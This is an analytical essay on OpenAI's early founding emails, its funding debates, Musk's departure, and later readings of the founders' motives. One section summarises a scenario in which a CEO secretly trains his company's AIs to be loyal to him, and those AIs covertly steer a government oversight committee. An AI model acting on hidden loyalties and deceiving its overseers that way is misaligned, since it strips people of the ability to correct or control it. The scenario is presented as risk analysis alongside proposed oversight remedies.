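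Altman still presents the choice in terms close to the founders' original ones. TechRadar quotes him as writing in 2026 that either "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralized way. The 2017 email was about a third possibility, in which one company has the AGI and must be kept from abusing it.

### The email in later work on seizures of power

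Researchers who study how people could use AI to seize power have since discussed the email. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a fictional chief executive who seizes power by secretly training his company's AIs to be loyal to him. Kastner wrote it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2 to 20 percent.

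The story assumes that developers learn to give AIs the goals they intend, but that checking an AI's goals remains difficult, so nobody discovers the plot. It also assumes that one company has a large lead and a power-hungry chief executive. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since developers who can't tell what goals an AI has can't easily be sure they gave it the right ones.

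In a footnote, Kastner quotes the passage about a dictatorship to show that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to reduce this risk. That is probably true, but Musk's 2015 complaints about DeepMind are better evidence of why they founded OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman wrote the email 21 months after the launch, and they were objecting to the structure of the planned company.

Kastner's scenario also exposes a weakness in the email's argument. Sutskever and Brockman thought about control in terms of titles, shares and who could fire whom, but the chief executive in the scenario doesn't need a majority of the votes. A government committee takes over the company's decisions and removes his special access, but the AIs advising it are already loyal to him. A better board wouldn't have helped unless it could also check how the company trained its AIs.

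Kastner's remedies are accordingly more concrete than "some other structure". Well before AIs become that capable, companies would have to let the government and the public see what they are doing. Later they would need tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive, and their internal AIs would have to follow the same rules of behavior as the ones they release. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. Kastner also warns that a small group could seize power in much the same way, a case that Sutskever and Brockman left out.

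A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle political manipulation by loyal AIs could raise the odds of a dictatorship more than tenfold. The commenter thought the odds started so low that even a tenfold increase wouldn't make success likely, but called this a low-confidence guess. Sutskever and Brockman hadn't claimed that a dictatorship was likely either, but they thought a small chance was reason enough to choose a different structure if somebody could find one that worked.

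## October 2017 to 2018: money, the Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

After the talks about forming a company collapsed, OpenAI was still a nonprofit that needed far more money than its donors were giving. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Musk had withheld funds during the negotiations and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered salaries and running costs.

Going back to the nonprofit did not settle who would control it. According to OpenAI's January 2026 account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement. They never accepted, because Musk would still have been free to start a competitor and they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money.

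A few weeks later Musk told them it was lucky that the company hadn't been formed, since it could never have raised enough money either. He now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that the merger would have given the lab a billion-dollar budget immediately, with exponential growth after that. Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

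The only reason OpenAI gives for the refusal in that December post is that its team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already given a better reason in the control email, where they objected even to buying a chip maker through Tesla because Tesla had a duty to its shareholders. A merger would have put the whole lab under that duty, with Musk in charge.

Brockman's notes from November record that they would rather stay a nonprofit than join Tesla. He thought the lab needed at most $150 million for 2018, but they told Musk that they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. By Brockman's account, Musk replied that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. Musk also complained that he had never expected to supply 70 percent of the cash, but he still encouraged them to try.

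### The coin offering

By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation raises money by selling new digital tokens to the public. Zilis later described OpenAI's version as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have received a claim on future computing power. OpenAI says that in mid-January Musk agreed to an ICO that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told the others they had solved the long-term funding problem. None of his published emails confirms this.

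On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the ICO and "possible unintended effects in the future". He planned to talk to the whole staff the next day, and thought it important to let them weigh in early. Musk replied, "Absolutely". (Four months earlier, Altman had complained that Brockman and Sutskever were telling the staff too much.)

Altman doesn't say what the unintended effects were. The staff may have worried about owing computing power to thousands of strangers whom OpenAI could neither choose nor easily buy out, but that is a guess. The exchange is one of the few in the correspondence in which the lab's safety researchers object to a plan and the founders take notice. It is less clear whether the researchers' objections stopped the plan. When Musk turned against the ICO ten days later, he gave a different reason, that everyone involved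 would lose their credibility. Brockman replied that the others had been moving toward the same view.

### "Certain failure"

On 31 January, Karpathy, who by then worked at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure. Forty-two minutes later, Musk forwarded the chart to the other founders and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

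Musk rejected the ICO in the same email and saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work, "Perhaps both simultaneously". Expanding OpenAI would need much larger donations and a more credible board. If things didn't improve, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI summarised this as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but he didn't write that in this email. He had wanted a merger since the autumn, but in the published emails he didn't call Tesla the only path until the next morning.

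### Brockman's reply

Brockman replied at about eleven that night, in an email that *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces with a few redactions. He agreed that the lab had to change course but argued for expanding it. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

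Over three years the lab would have to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team, which would work on algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He wanted the staff to grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He also wrote, without explaining how, that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", in the next three years.

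Under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", he listed what the lab had to do to keep it:

- It should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity.
- It should put more and more effort into the control problem, and not treat safety as the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed elsewhere.
- It should give governments policy advice they could trust.
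- It should "be perceived" as serving the research community, and keep other labs honest and open by its example.

The second item contains the email's most quoted line: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman wanted the lab to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI would rather lose to a rival than destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

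### Conviction or asset

You can read this as a statement of what Brockman privately believed about the danger. The remark about everyone dying gives a reason for caution that would hold even if nobody were watching, and he was contemptuous of labs whose safety work was only for show. He was also writing to a man who had complained that day about losing to Google and presumably didn't want to hear that losing was sometimes acceptable.

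But Brockman's wording supports a less flattering reading, in which safety was an asset. He called the moral high ground a tool and presented the four commitments as the way to keep it. He wanted to "communicate" an outlook and to "be perceived" in a certain way. Later in the email he admitted that OpenAI was losing people over pay but almost nothing else, so a good cause helped a lot in recruiting. The founders had known this since launch day in 2015. Altman told Musk that day that the new staff were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, and Musk told the staff that they had right on theirs.

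Brockman may have borrowed the phrase from Musk. In the notes OpenAI published of the September 2017 call about forming a company, Musk says they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and Brockman answers "yep". Musk was worried about how giving up the nonprofit form would look.

Both readings can be true, just as a doctor can care about patients and also know that a reputation for caring brings in more of them. To tell the readings apart, we would need a case where the lab gave something up for safety and nobody outside would notice, and the email contains none. Brockman gave a headcount target for every year but didn't say how many of those people would work on safety.

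Brockman's forecast also made it easier to promise not to race. He expected to solve safety in three years and told donors that AGI was possible within ten, so he had little reason to expect a choice between being safe and being first. If he had expected safety to take longer than building AGI, the promise would have meant giving up much more. The three years ended in January 2021, and nobody has solved the problem. In May 2026 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", was still working on how to keep the world safe from advanced AI, according to Piedmont Exedra.

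Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from the testimony that any AI leader would struggle to claim moral superiority.

### Karpathy's case for Tesla

An hour after Brockman's email, Karpathy sent Musk his own answer. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers, and he guessed it now spent around half a billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit and could easily afford it. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might be sufficient, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't reach that scale.

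Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, but he thought that building a product would take years and distract from research, and that investors might push the lab in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more cars and trucks, and the revenue would pay for AI research. He saw no other option that might bring in Google-scale money within a decade.

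Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever shortly before four in the morning and called it "exactly right". He thought the chance of counterbalancing Google was small even with Tesla, but wrote that "it just isn't zero".

Karpathy worked for Tesla and for Musk, so he wasn't a neutral adviser, but his point about scale has held up well. According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me OpenAI executive says at trial*, Brockman testified that OpenAI now spends $50 billion a year on computing, up from $30 million in 2017. Karpathy was wrong about where the money could come from. A LessWrong commenter noted that neither he nor Musk foresaw that Microsoft might want to invest, or that investors would accept a limit on their profits.

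### Musk leaves

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. Achiam, who had joined a few months earlier, testified that 50 or 60 people attended, nearly the whole lab. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of his account, Musk said that Tesla would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers as OpenAI, which created a conflict of interest. Musk also said that OpenAI wasn't catching up with DeepMind and that he wanted to move faster on his own.

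Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam told him that such a race was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass". At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy of a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

Brockman recalled Musk saying that if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, "then there's no purpose", TechCentral.ie reported. Both witnesses had reason to make Musk look reckless. Brockman was a defendant with a stake worth $30 billion, and Achiam admitted that his own was worth more than $10 million. But the argument Brockman attributed to Musk isn't stupid, and it is close to Scott Alexander's point that Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The reply, which is in Brockman's email, is that a careful lab gains nothing by winning if it has to become careless to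 do so. The safety staff's objection was also a little awkward for OpenAI, because its founders had started the lab to get to AGI before Google.

OpenAI says Musk told the staff that he supported them in finding their own way to raise billions. Altman testified that Musk's departure improved morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" style, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers also showed messages suggesting that Musk had tried to hire people away from OpenAI while he was still on its board.

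On 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was "still technically on the board" and had to send Altman a one-line resignation with effect from 20 February. In the same email she told him about OpenAI's fundraising and about three candidates for Tesla's AI team. She advised against joining OpenAI's board herself for the moment and suggested remaining "an ambiguous advisor".

### Capped returns and the draft Charter

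That email also contains the correspondence's first sketch of what became OpenAI's capped-profit company. Altman had dropped the ICO and was thinking of letting four or five large corporations invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. Zilis reported that the corporations seemed willing "just for access reasons". If they mainly wanted early access to the technology, a cap on profits would not limit that access, which fits badly with Brockman's 2016 promise that the benefits would go to the world rather than to any one institution.

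By late April the plan was a subsidiary with "a fixed maximum return". Altman hoped to raise a first round within four to six weeks, mostly from Hoffman. Zilis added that OpenAI's Dota program was improving so quickly that some staff feared AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April, a week before he planned to publish it. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine". The draft turned Brockman's "better red than dead" into a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that had good values and was close to AGI. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". This is much more precise than anything in Brockman's email, and a lab that wanted only a good reputation could have promised less. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and its founders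 had spent three years describing their main rival as a would-be dictator.

Brockman had linked the duty to humanity to remaining a nonprofit. The draft Charter keeps the duty but omits the word "nonprofit". Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and would try to minimise conflicts of interest. He was already designing the investment when he sent the draft.

### Two reasons to publish less

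The draft Charter also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce OpenAI's publishing, a public version of what Sutskever had written in the openness email. Two months earlier, Karpathy had given Musk a different reason to worry about publishing. He argued that rivals can copy a published algorithm almost at once, and that an algorithm does little until somebody runs it at scale, which Google could do. He said a lab that couldn't compete but kept publishing might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

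Karpathy's remedy was Tesla's money. He didn't recommend secrecy, but his argument about competitors is a reason for it. A lab worried about safety should hold back dangerous results and share more of its safety research, as the draft Charter promised. If the lab is worried about competitors, it should hold back anything useful, even if it is harmless, and a safety technique that also makes a better product would be among the first things it withheld.

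Critics want to know whether safety or commercial rivalry was the reason for secrecy, because outsiders usually can't see what a lab has withheld. Safety doesn't justify hiding a system's flaws from regulators or outside testers, but commercial rivalry gives a company a motive to hide them, and that motive grows with its revenue.

Musk thought a victory for Google would be a catastrophe. On that view, the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy merge, because anything that slows Google makes the world safer. But every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and so defend any commercial secret as a safety measure.

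The 2018 emails show that the founders had seen Karpathy's competitive argument for publishing less when they wrote a Charter that gives only safety and security as reasons to do so. They don't show that OpenAI had adopted his argument. Karpathy no longer worked there, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever never cite competition as a reason to publish less in that year's published messages. Brockman did write that "we don't encourage paper writing", but he was explaining a poor showing on a chart, and he still wanted OpenAI to set an example of openness.

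The emails are more awkward for Musk. In 2016 he agreed, with a "Yup", to secrecy for the sake of safety. In February 2018 he called an email that contained the competitive argument "exactly right", although he was mainly endorsing its conclusion about Tesla.

### "Not 1%"

On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk a friendly update. He wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and had enough money for about two years, and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk replied, "Sounds good". In 2016 he had written that the proposed terms of an earlier Microsoft deal made him feel "nauseous", as Transformer reported.

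Nine days later, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was 0 percent, "Not 1%". Several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, he said, because the lab needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared it to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

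In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that Musk left "saying that our probability of success was 0". He may have said so aloud in February, but his written estimate came ten months later and was conditional. He was right that OpenAI would need billions. On 6 March 2019, Altman told him that OpenAI had created a capped-profit company and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

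## 2024: what readers concluded about the founders' motives

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI every week in the newsletter thezvi, declined to give a verdict when the court exhibits came out in November 2024. In *AI #91* he wrote that the emails "paint a very clear picture on many fronts" and told his readers to go through them and draw their own conclusions, though his heading for the item, "The Mask Comes Off", suggested his own view. Other readers stated their conclusions and disagreed considerably about what the emails showed.

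### "Humanitarian posturing"

Some people had made up their minds before they saw any emails. The day after Musk first sued, Olson (2024), in *Elon Musk Is Right About OpenAI’s Hypocrisy*, welcomed the lawsuit for drawing attention to the "endless humanitarian posturing by AI businesses". After OpenAI first released emails, Alex Kantrowitz wrote in Big Technology that Musk might well show OpenAI's "true nature" as a for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft. Ingram asked whether the talk about the good of humanity had been "just an act, or a smokescreen". He didn't quite answer, but he thought Altman had seen, or pretended to see, a benefit in a nonprofit, and had also wanted to reach AGI as fast as possible while making as much money as possible.

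The emails give this view some support, because the founders often discussed their mission as an asset. In November 2015 Musk wanted two versions of the launch announcement, one to get the public rooting for them and a more detailed one for recruits. In January 2018 Brockman told him that the mission would "increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near". Brockman also suggested adding the head of the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI development, to the board. He wrote that Hassabis had created the body "to steal OpenAI's thunder", and that its head would bring "a lot of outside credibility". He seems to have seen the Partnership as a rival's publicity and wanted some of it for OpenAI.

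People who believe in a cause also need money, recruits and a good name, so the founders' need for these doesn't show that their concern about AI was posturing. Calling it posturing requires some sign that they believed something else in private, and in the emails released in 2024 they describe the danger to one another in much the same terms as they did in public.

One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* no longer saw any "sincere ethics motivations" in Musk or OpenAI. The commenter cited Musk's sale of verification badges on X, his social network, and OpenAI's practice of giving selected companies early access to its models. Both are fair complaints about their later behavior but weak evidence about what anyone wanted in 2015.

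### "Confused in our own favor"

Another commenter replied that there is rarely a sharp line between ethics and self-interest. "People aren't lying, they're just confused," the commenter wrote, adding that everyone is "confused in our own favor to one degree or another". The commenter thought Musk definitely believes he is doing the best thing for humanity, and Altman probably does too. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter called the founders' motives a mix, "noble and selfish, conscious and unconscious".

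This is a claim about motivated reasoning, in which a person chooses, from several defensible answers to a hard question, the one that suits them. If the founders reasoned this way, their uncertain judgements should all favour their own interests, and most of them do. They decided that nobody could stop AI, so they might as well build it, and that Google couldn't be trusted with it, so somebody else had to lead. They supported publishing while they needed to attract scientists, and preferred a nonprofit until they needed billions of dollars. Each of these judgements is defensible, but it's suspicious that they all gave the founders a bigger lab or more freedom to act.

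Emails by people who founded an AI lab will contain arguments for founding one, even if they all reasoned honestly. People who considered the same questions in 2015 and concluded that a new lab would do harm didn't start one, and no lawsuit has made their emails public. This makes the founders' arguments less suspicious. The founders also reached a few conclusions that didn't suit them, such as the objection to Musk's terms in the email about control and the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival.

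The mixed-motives view is probably true of the founders, as it is of most people, but it can explain almost any act as the result of either the noble motive or the selfish one. It is informative only when the two motives conflict, as they did for Sutskever and Brockman in September 2017. They put the prospect of shares first for about three weeks, then changed their minds at the risk of losing Musk. Musk faced a similar choice when they asked him to accept limits on his power, and he ended the talks, though he also gave up the company. The published emails contain hardly any such choice by Altman, the founder most readers in 2024 wanted to judge.

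Another commenter argued that if nearly everyone's ethics are muddled, it is safer in business to assume the other party is ethically closer to the 50th percentile than to the 99.99th. A donor or an employee could follow that advice without knowing what Altman really wanted.

### Rivalry and bad philosophy

Some readers thought the founders had cared about safety but had failed because of their rivalries. One commenter blamed the whole race on "a couple of smart guys", Musk and Larry Page, who "couldn't get their philosophy or their communication right-enough". If the two had talked more carefully about what it would mean for machines to succeed humans, Page would probably have explained that he wanted successors who valued what people value, and Musk wouldn't have felt he had to build a competitor.

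The first of two objections was that Musk would have found another reason to start his own lab if he hadn't quarrelled with Page. The commenter who argued this also expected ambitious people to fall out if they hadn't settled at the start who would have ultimate control. OpenAI fits that well, since it began with two co-chairs and less than two years later both wanted to be chief executive.

The other objector doubted that better philosophy would have changed anything. The objector said it would help only if powerful people used philosophy to make decisions, could tell careful philosophy from careless, and then arrived at the views common on LessWrong. But billionaires almost never use philosophy to guide their giving, the objector argued, it is hard to recognise expertise in a field you don't know, and most academics in 2014 didn't share Bostrom's views on AI.

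The emails support the second objector. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a warning that linked to a careful argument against open-sourcing AI, and he and Sutskever accepted its main point within an hour. They agreed to publish less later on, but nobody suggested that the argument might be a reason to reconsider the lab, and it did not affect the rivalry.

Transformer described the emails as a record of mistrust, and Futurism wrote that Sutskever had "good reason for worry" about an AGI dictatorship. Readers generally judged Sutskever most favorably. One LessWrong commenter wrote that he "seemed to genuinely believe in the original mission", and that ambition and ego had at least partly driven Altman and Musk. That may well be right, but after leaving OpenAI in 2024 Sutskever founded another company to build a safe superhuman AI. So the founder readers trusted most has twice responded to the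 danger by starting a lab. This doesn't make him insincere, but it suggests that replacing the others with more sincere people wouldn't necessarily have reduced the number of competitors.

OpenAI blamed the rivalry on Musk. In a statement that Fortune quoted in March 2024, the other founders said they were sad about a man they had admired, who "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". When OpenAI released more emails in December, Engadget called it "pretty clear" what the company was trying to do. In *AI #95*, Mowshowitz agreed that Musk "does not come out of that looking great", but wrote that in OpenAI's place he wouldn't have released the emails. He didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that they show the other founders planning a for-profit company too.

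### Whether sincerity matters

According to a short summary in AInauten's *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman battle is a distraction*, the journalist Karen Hao argued during the 2026 trial that asking whether Altman is untrustworthy, or whether Musk is even worse, distracts from deeper problems with AI. She wanted people to look at how AI is governed instead. Sutskever and Brockman had reasoned similarly in the control email. They were willing to believe that Musk didn't intend to keep control of AGI, but still objected to a structure that would let him.

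By this standard, what the founders built matters most. Ingram went back to OpenAI's 2019 explanation of its new capped-profit company. OpenAI promised to put the mission before returns and said it was committed to this "legally and personally". It also said it might update the arrangement "as the world changes". The people the structure was supposed to restrain could also redesign it. Ingram thought the 2019 promises "might as well have been written in disappearing ink", because by late 2024 OpenAI was planning to take the company out of the nonprofit's control.

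Mowshowitz didn't believe that OpenAI intended to pay the nonprofit fairly for what it was giving up. The nonprofit ultimately kept formal control, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued its stake at about $130 billion. This was better than the plan Ingram was criticising, but it came after a long public fight, so it is poor evidence that the founders' structure would have protected the mission by itself.

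Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was more pessimistic about formal structures. In posts that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that reading the early emails had made him think about "the real levers that move the world", which people rarely see. He called most of the rest "kayfabe", the wrestling term for staged events presented as real. He expected the gap between legal precedent and real power to grow as people took AGI more seriously, citing the fight over OpenAI's board as an example.

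If Ngo is right, a structure that is good on paper can fail because the people with real power don't obey it, and then their character matters again. Hao's advice therefore works best for rules that outsiders can enforce. Rules the founders wrote for themselves depended on the founders' willingness to follow them against their own interests, which is a large part of what people mean by sincerity.

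### Who was reading

Nearly everyone in the emails published in 2024 wanted something from the person they were writing to. In June 2015 Altman hoped Musk would visit the new lab about once a month, and told him that if he didn't have time, his public support would still probably be "really helpful for recruiting". Altman knew what Musk feared, and would have told him that safety came first whether or not he meant it. The statement is therefore not evidence of Altman's sincerity, because a sincere person was no more likely to write it than an insincere one.

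His message of January 2018 about the coin offering is better evidence. He told Musk about the safety team's objections to a plan he was considering, which gave Musk a reason to say no. Someone who cared only about the money might have kept quiet. But he was about to tell the whole staff, so Musk would probably have heard about them anyway.

When Brockman wrote ten days later, he was trying to keep Musk involved. He began by praising Musk's "focus on the big picture" and also gave an optimistic forecast about safety, both of which served that aim. His remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies did not help him keep Musk, so it deserves more weight as evidence of his motives.

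Zilis's notes look more neutral. In August 2017 she told Musk that she was "not advocating for any of this", and he needed accurate information to negotiate. But the notes were private only from some of the people involved. She and another of Musk's aides were copied on the control email, so the founders knew how close she was to him. Two days later Altman asked to talk to her. He could expect his complaints about Brockman and Sutskever, and his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, to reach Musk, and they did that evening.

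According to Zilis's notes in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman said that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google. Brockman was bargaining over shares at the time and had a reason to exaggerate. But he had already mentioned "the numbers they threw at Ilya", meaning Google's offer, in a February 2016 email when he was only asking Musk what to pay new recruits. Details mentioned in passing like this are often more reliable than statements of principle. According to the same email, Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock.

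Some of the scientists gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI, and Brockman's figures showing this are more convincing because he wasn't trying to prove that anyone was an idealist. But safety may not have been their reason, because a scientist might also accept less pay for good colleagues and the freedom to publish.

Admissions against the writer's own interest deserve the most weight, since people seldom invent things that make them look bad. The obvious example is Sutskever and Brockman's admission that shares had influenced their decisions. Some caution is still sensible, because admitting a fault is also a good way to persuade people. They were asking Musk and Altman to reconsider the whole deal, and it was easier to question the two men's motives after criticising their own. But they also wrote that they might lose both men as a result, and one of them did leave within months.

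A week earlier, in his proposal for the new company's board, Musk wrote that a quarter of the votes was his "min comfort level", even on a board that might decide the fate of the world. This admission, which may have been unintentional, counts against the idea that he wanted only temporary influence. It also counts against the idea that he insisted on permanent majority control, unless he was understating his demands to close the deal.

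Someone who writes for an audience may still be sincere. Ngo said he hadn't thought that working at OpenAI affected what he posted online until he quit and saw how wrong he was. Mowshowitz thought this was true of pretty much everyone. In a discussion of Altman's public statements under *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, one commenter had the impression that he says different things depending on what helps his goals. Another wanted to track down his exact words first, because a person with a complicated view may show different parts of it to different people. The test is whether those parts are consistent, and Altman's private plan to keep some work closed is inconsistent with his public promise that everything would be available to everyone.

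### What silence can show

One commenter on Habryka's page thought, based on leaked emails from other cases, that powerful people never meet to reason about consequences. The commenter had found no such talk in the minutes, no later references to it and no requests to arrange it. The commenter added, "Talk of ethics usually just gets you excluded from the power talk."

The more likely a careful discussion of the dangers was to appear in the published emails, the more its absence suggests that OpenAI's founders never had one. A reader might start out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that they did. If such a discussion had a 40 percent chance of appearing in the emails, finding none should lower the reader's estimate to about 38 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. The 10 percent figure seems closer to the truth, because lawyers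 chose the emails for a dispute about money and control, and the founders often talked by phone.

In the control email, Sutskever and Brockman refer to an earlier conversation in which Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they ask all four founders to meet that day, so the founders weren't silent in the way the commenter describes. The commenter's remark about exclusion fits what happened next better, since Musk ended the talks in nine minutes and Altman said he needed ten days away. But Musk left OpenAI, while Sutskever and Brockman stayed.

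One person replied that Musk and Altman had read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom. That, like Altman's thoughtful 2015 posts about AGI, shows that the two knew the arguments, but not that they had worked through them. The person who replied also thought it clear that the founders had held "lengthy, reflective discussions" from the beginning, but offered less evidence for that. One reader said that *Superintelligence* had made it harder to think clearly, because it draws many distinctions and makes few claims.

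In a separate exchange about Musk and Page, someone argued that quick emails are not strong evidence that people failed to think carefully elsewhere. That is right, and it applies to Musk's "Yup" as much as to his quarrel with Page. The critic answered that the two men's discussions hadn't been careful *enough*, which is a better criticism because it doesn't depend on what the emails leave out.

In OpenAI's case, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the control email that they hadn't been thinking seriously about what success would mean. They were two of the four people making the decisions and had no reason to make themselves sound more careless than they were, so their admission is much stronger evidence for the critics than anything missing from the emails. It does not cover Musk or Altman, and it may not cover every kind of danger, since the email is about who would control AGI.

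### The older suspicions

Before 2024 some critics suspected that the founders had never meant to be fully open. The emails largely confirm this, since Altman planned from June 2015 to keep some work private. The suspicion that the founders wanted to be in charge is harder to settle. There is plenty of evidence about Musk, who stated his demands in numbers, but for Altman there are only his colleagues' unanswered questions about why he wanted to be chief executive.

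Critics also feared that a second rich lab would start a race. The emails show that the founders hardly discussed this possibility, but they can't show how much sooner AGI will arrive because of OpenAI. That depends on what Google and others would have done if OpenAI hadn't existed.

The main correspondence ends in early 2019, so it can't show why OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, or whether the board was right that year to say that Altman hadn't been candid. Ingram connected the board's complaint with the distrust of Altman in 2017, but the two could have had different causes.

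The accusation that Altman deceived Musk from the start depends on what Altman intended in 2015, since changing his mind later would break a promise but wouldn't mean he lied when he made it. The emails show all four founders, including Musk, turning toward a for-profit in the summer of 2017. They don't show what Altman privately intended in 2015, because his emails from then were addressed to Musk, the person he allegedly deceived. To tell whether Altman and his partners meant what they told Musk, a reader would need something they wrote without expecting him to see it.

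## 2025 to 2026: private notes, testimony and the verdict

Brockman kept a private journal on his computer during the quarrels of 2017. OpenAI had to hand it over in discovery, and passages began to appear in public court filings in January 2026. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, thought the journal would probably be a major problem for the defendants. For readers interested in the founders' motives, it was a rare chance to see what one of them wrote when he didn't expect Musk to read it.

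### "What will take me to $1B?"

In September 2017, while the founders were bargaining over the new company, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that he also thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

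Musk's lawyers presented the billion-dollar question as proof that Brockman cared more about his own wealth than the mission. Brockman testified that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. He called the publicity "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of anything in the journal.

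A billion dollars was a plausible goal. The share table that Brockman and Sutskever proposed that month would have given Brockman 11.01 percent of the company. Ignoring later dilution, that stake would have reached $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. By the time of the trial, his actual stake was worth almost $30 billion.

Readers in 2024 already knew that money had influenced Brockman, because he and Sutskever admitted it in the control email. His journal confirms this and gives a figure. In the email, he told Musk that the planned structure could lead to an AGI dictatorship, but the journal shows that he also privately wanted to be free of Musk and to protect his own financial prospects. His objection to a dictatorship may still have been sincere, but refusing Musk's terms was less of a sacrifice than it seemed in 2024, because he also had selfish reasons to refuse.

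### The entries of 6 November

By November the talks about a company had failed, and Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. OpenAI published long extracts from Brockman's notes of 6 November to answer the snippets in Musk's court filing. After breakfast with Sutskever that day, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He ranked a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do something of their own third.

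The most damaging lines are about what to tell Musk. Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* summarized this as Brockman calling the nonprofit mission "a lie". That summary is wrong, because he was explaining why he shouldn't make a promise. He immediately drafted something they could say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape".

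Fortune placed these lines after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. But in OpenAI's extract they come before Brockman's account of a meeting with Musk, and they read like preparation for it. If OpenAI printed the notes in order, Brockman was looking for something true to say rather than planning a lie.

Brockman is harder to defend a few lines later. He wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk could "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him, since they still hoped for a for-profit "just without him".

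OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever broke no promise because they never accepted Musk's terms, and that they had told Musk and his staff they preferred a B-corp. But this doesn't address Brockman's note that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI doesn't claim that anybody told Musk this. The notes are good evidence that the two men hid from Musk that they wanted him gone, but weaker evidence that anyone promised to keep the nonprofit while secretly planning to drop it.

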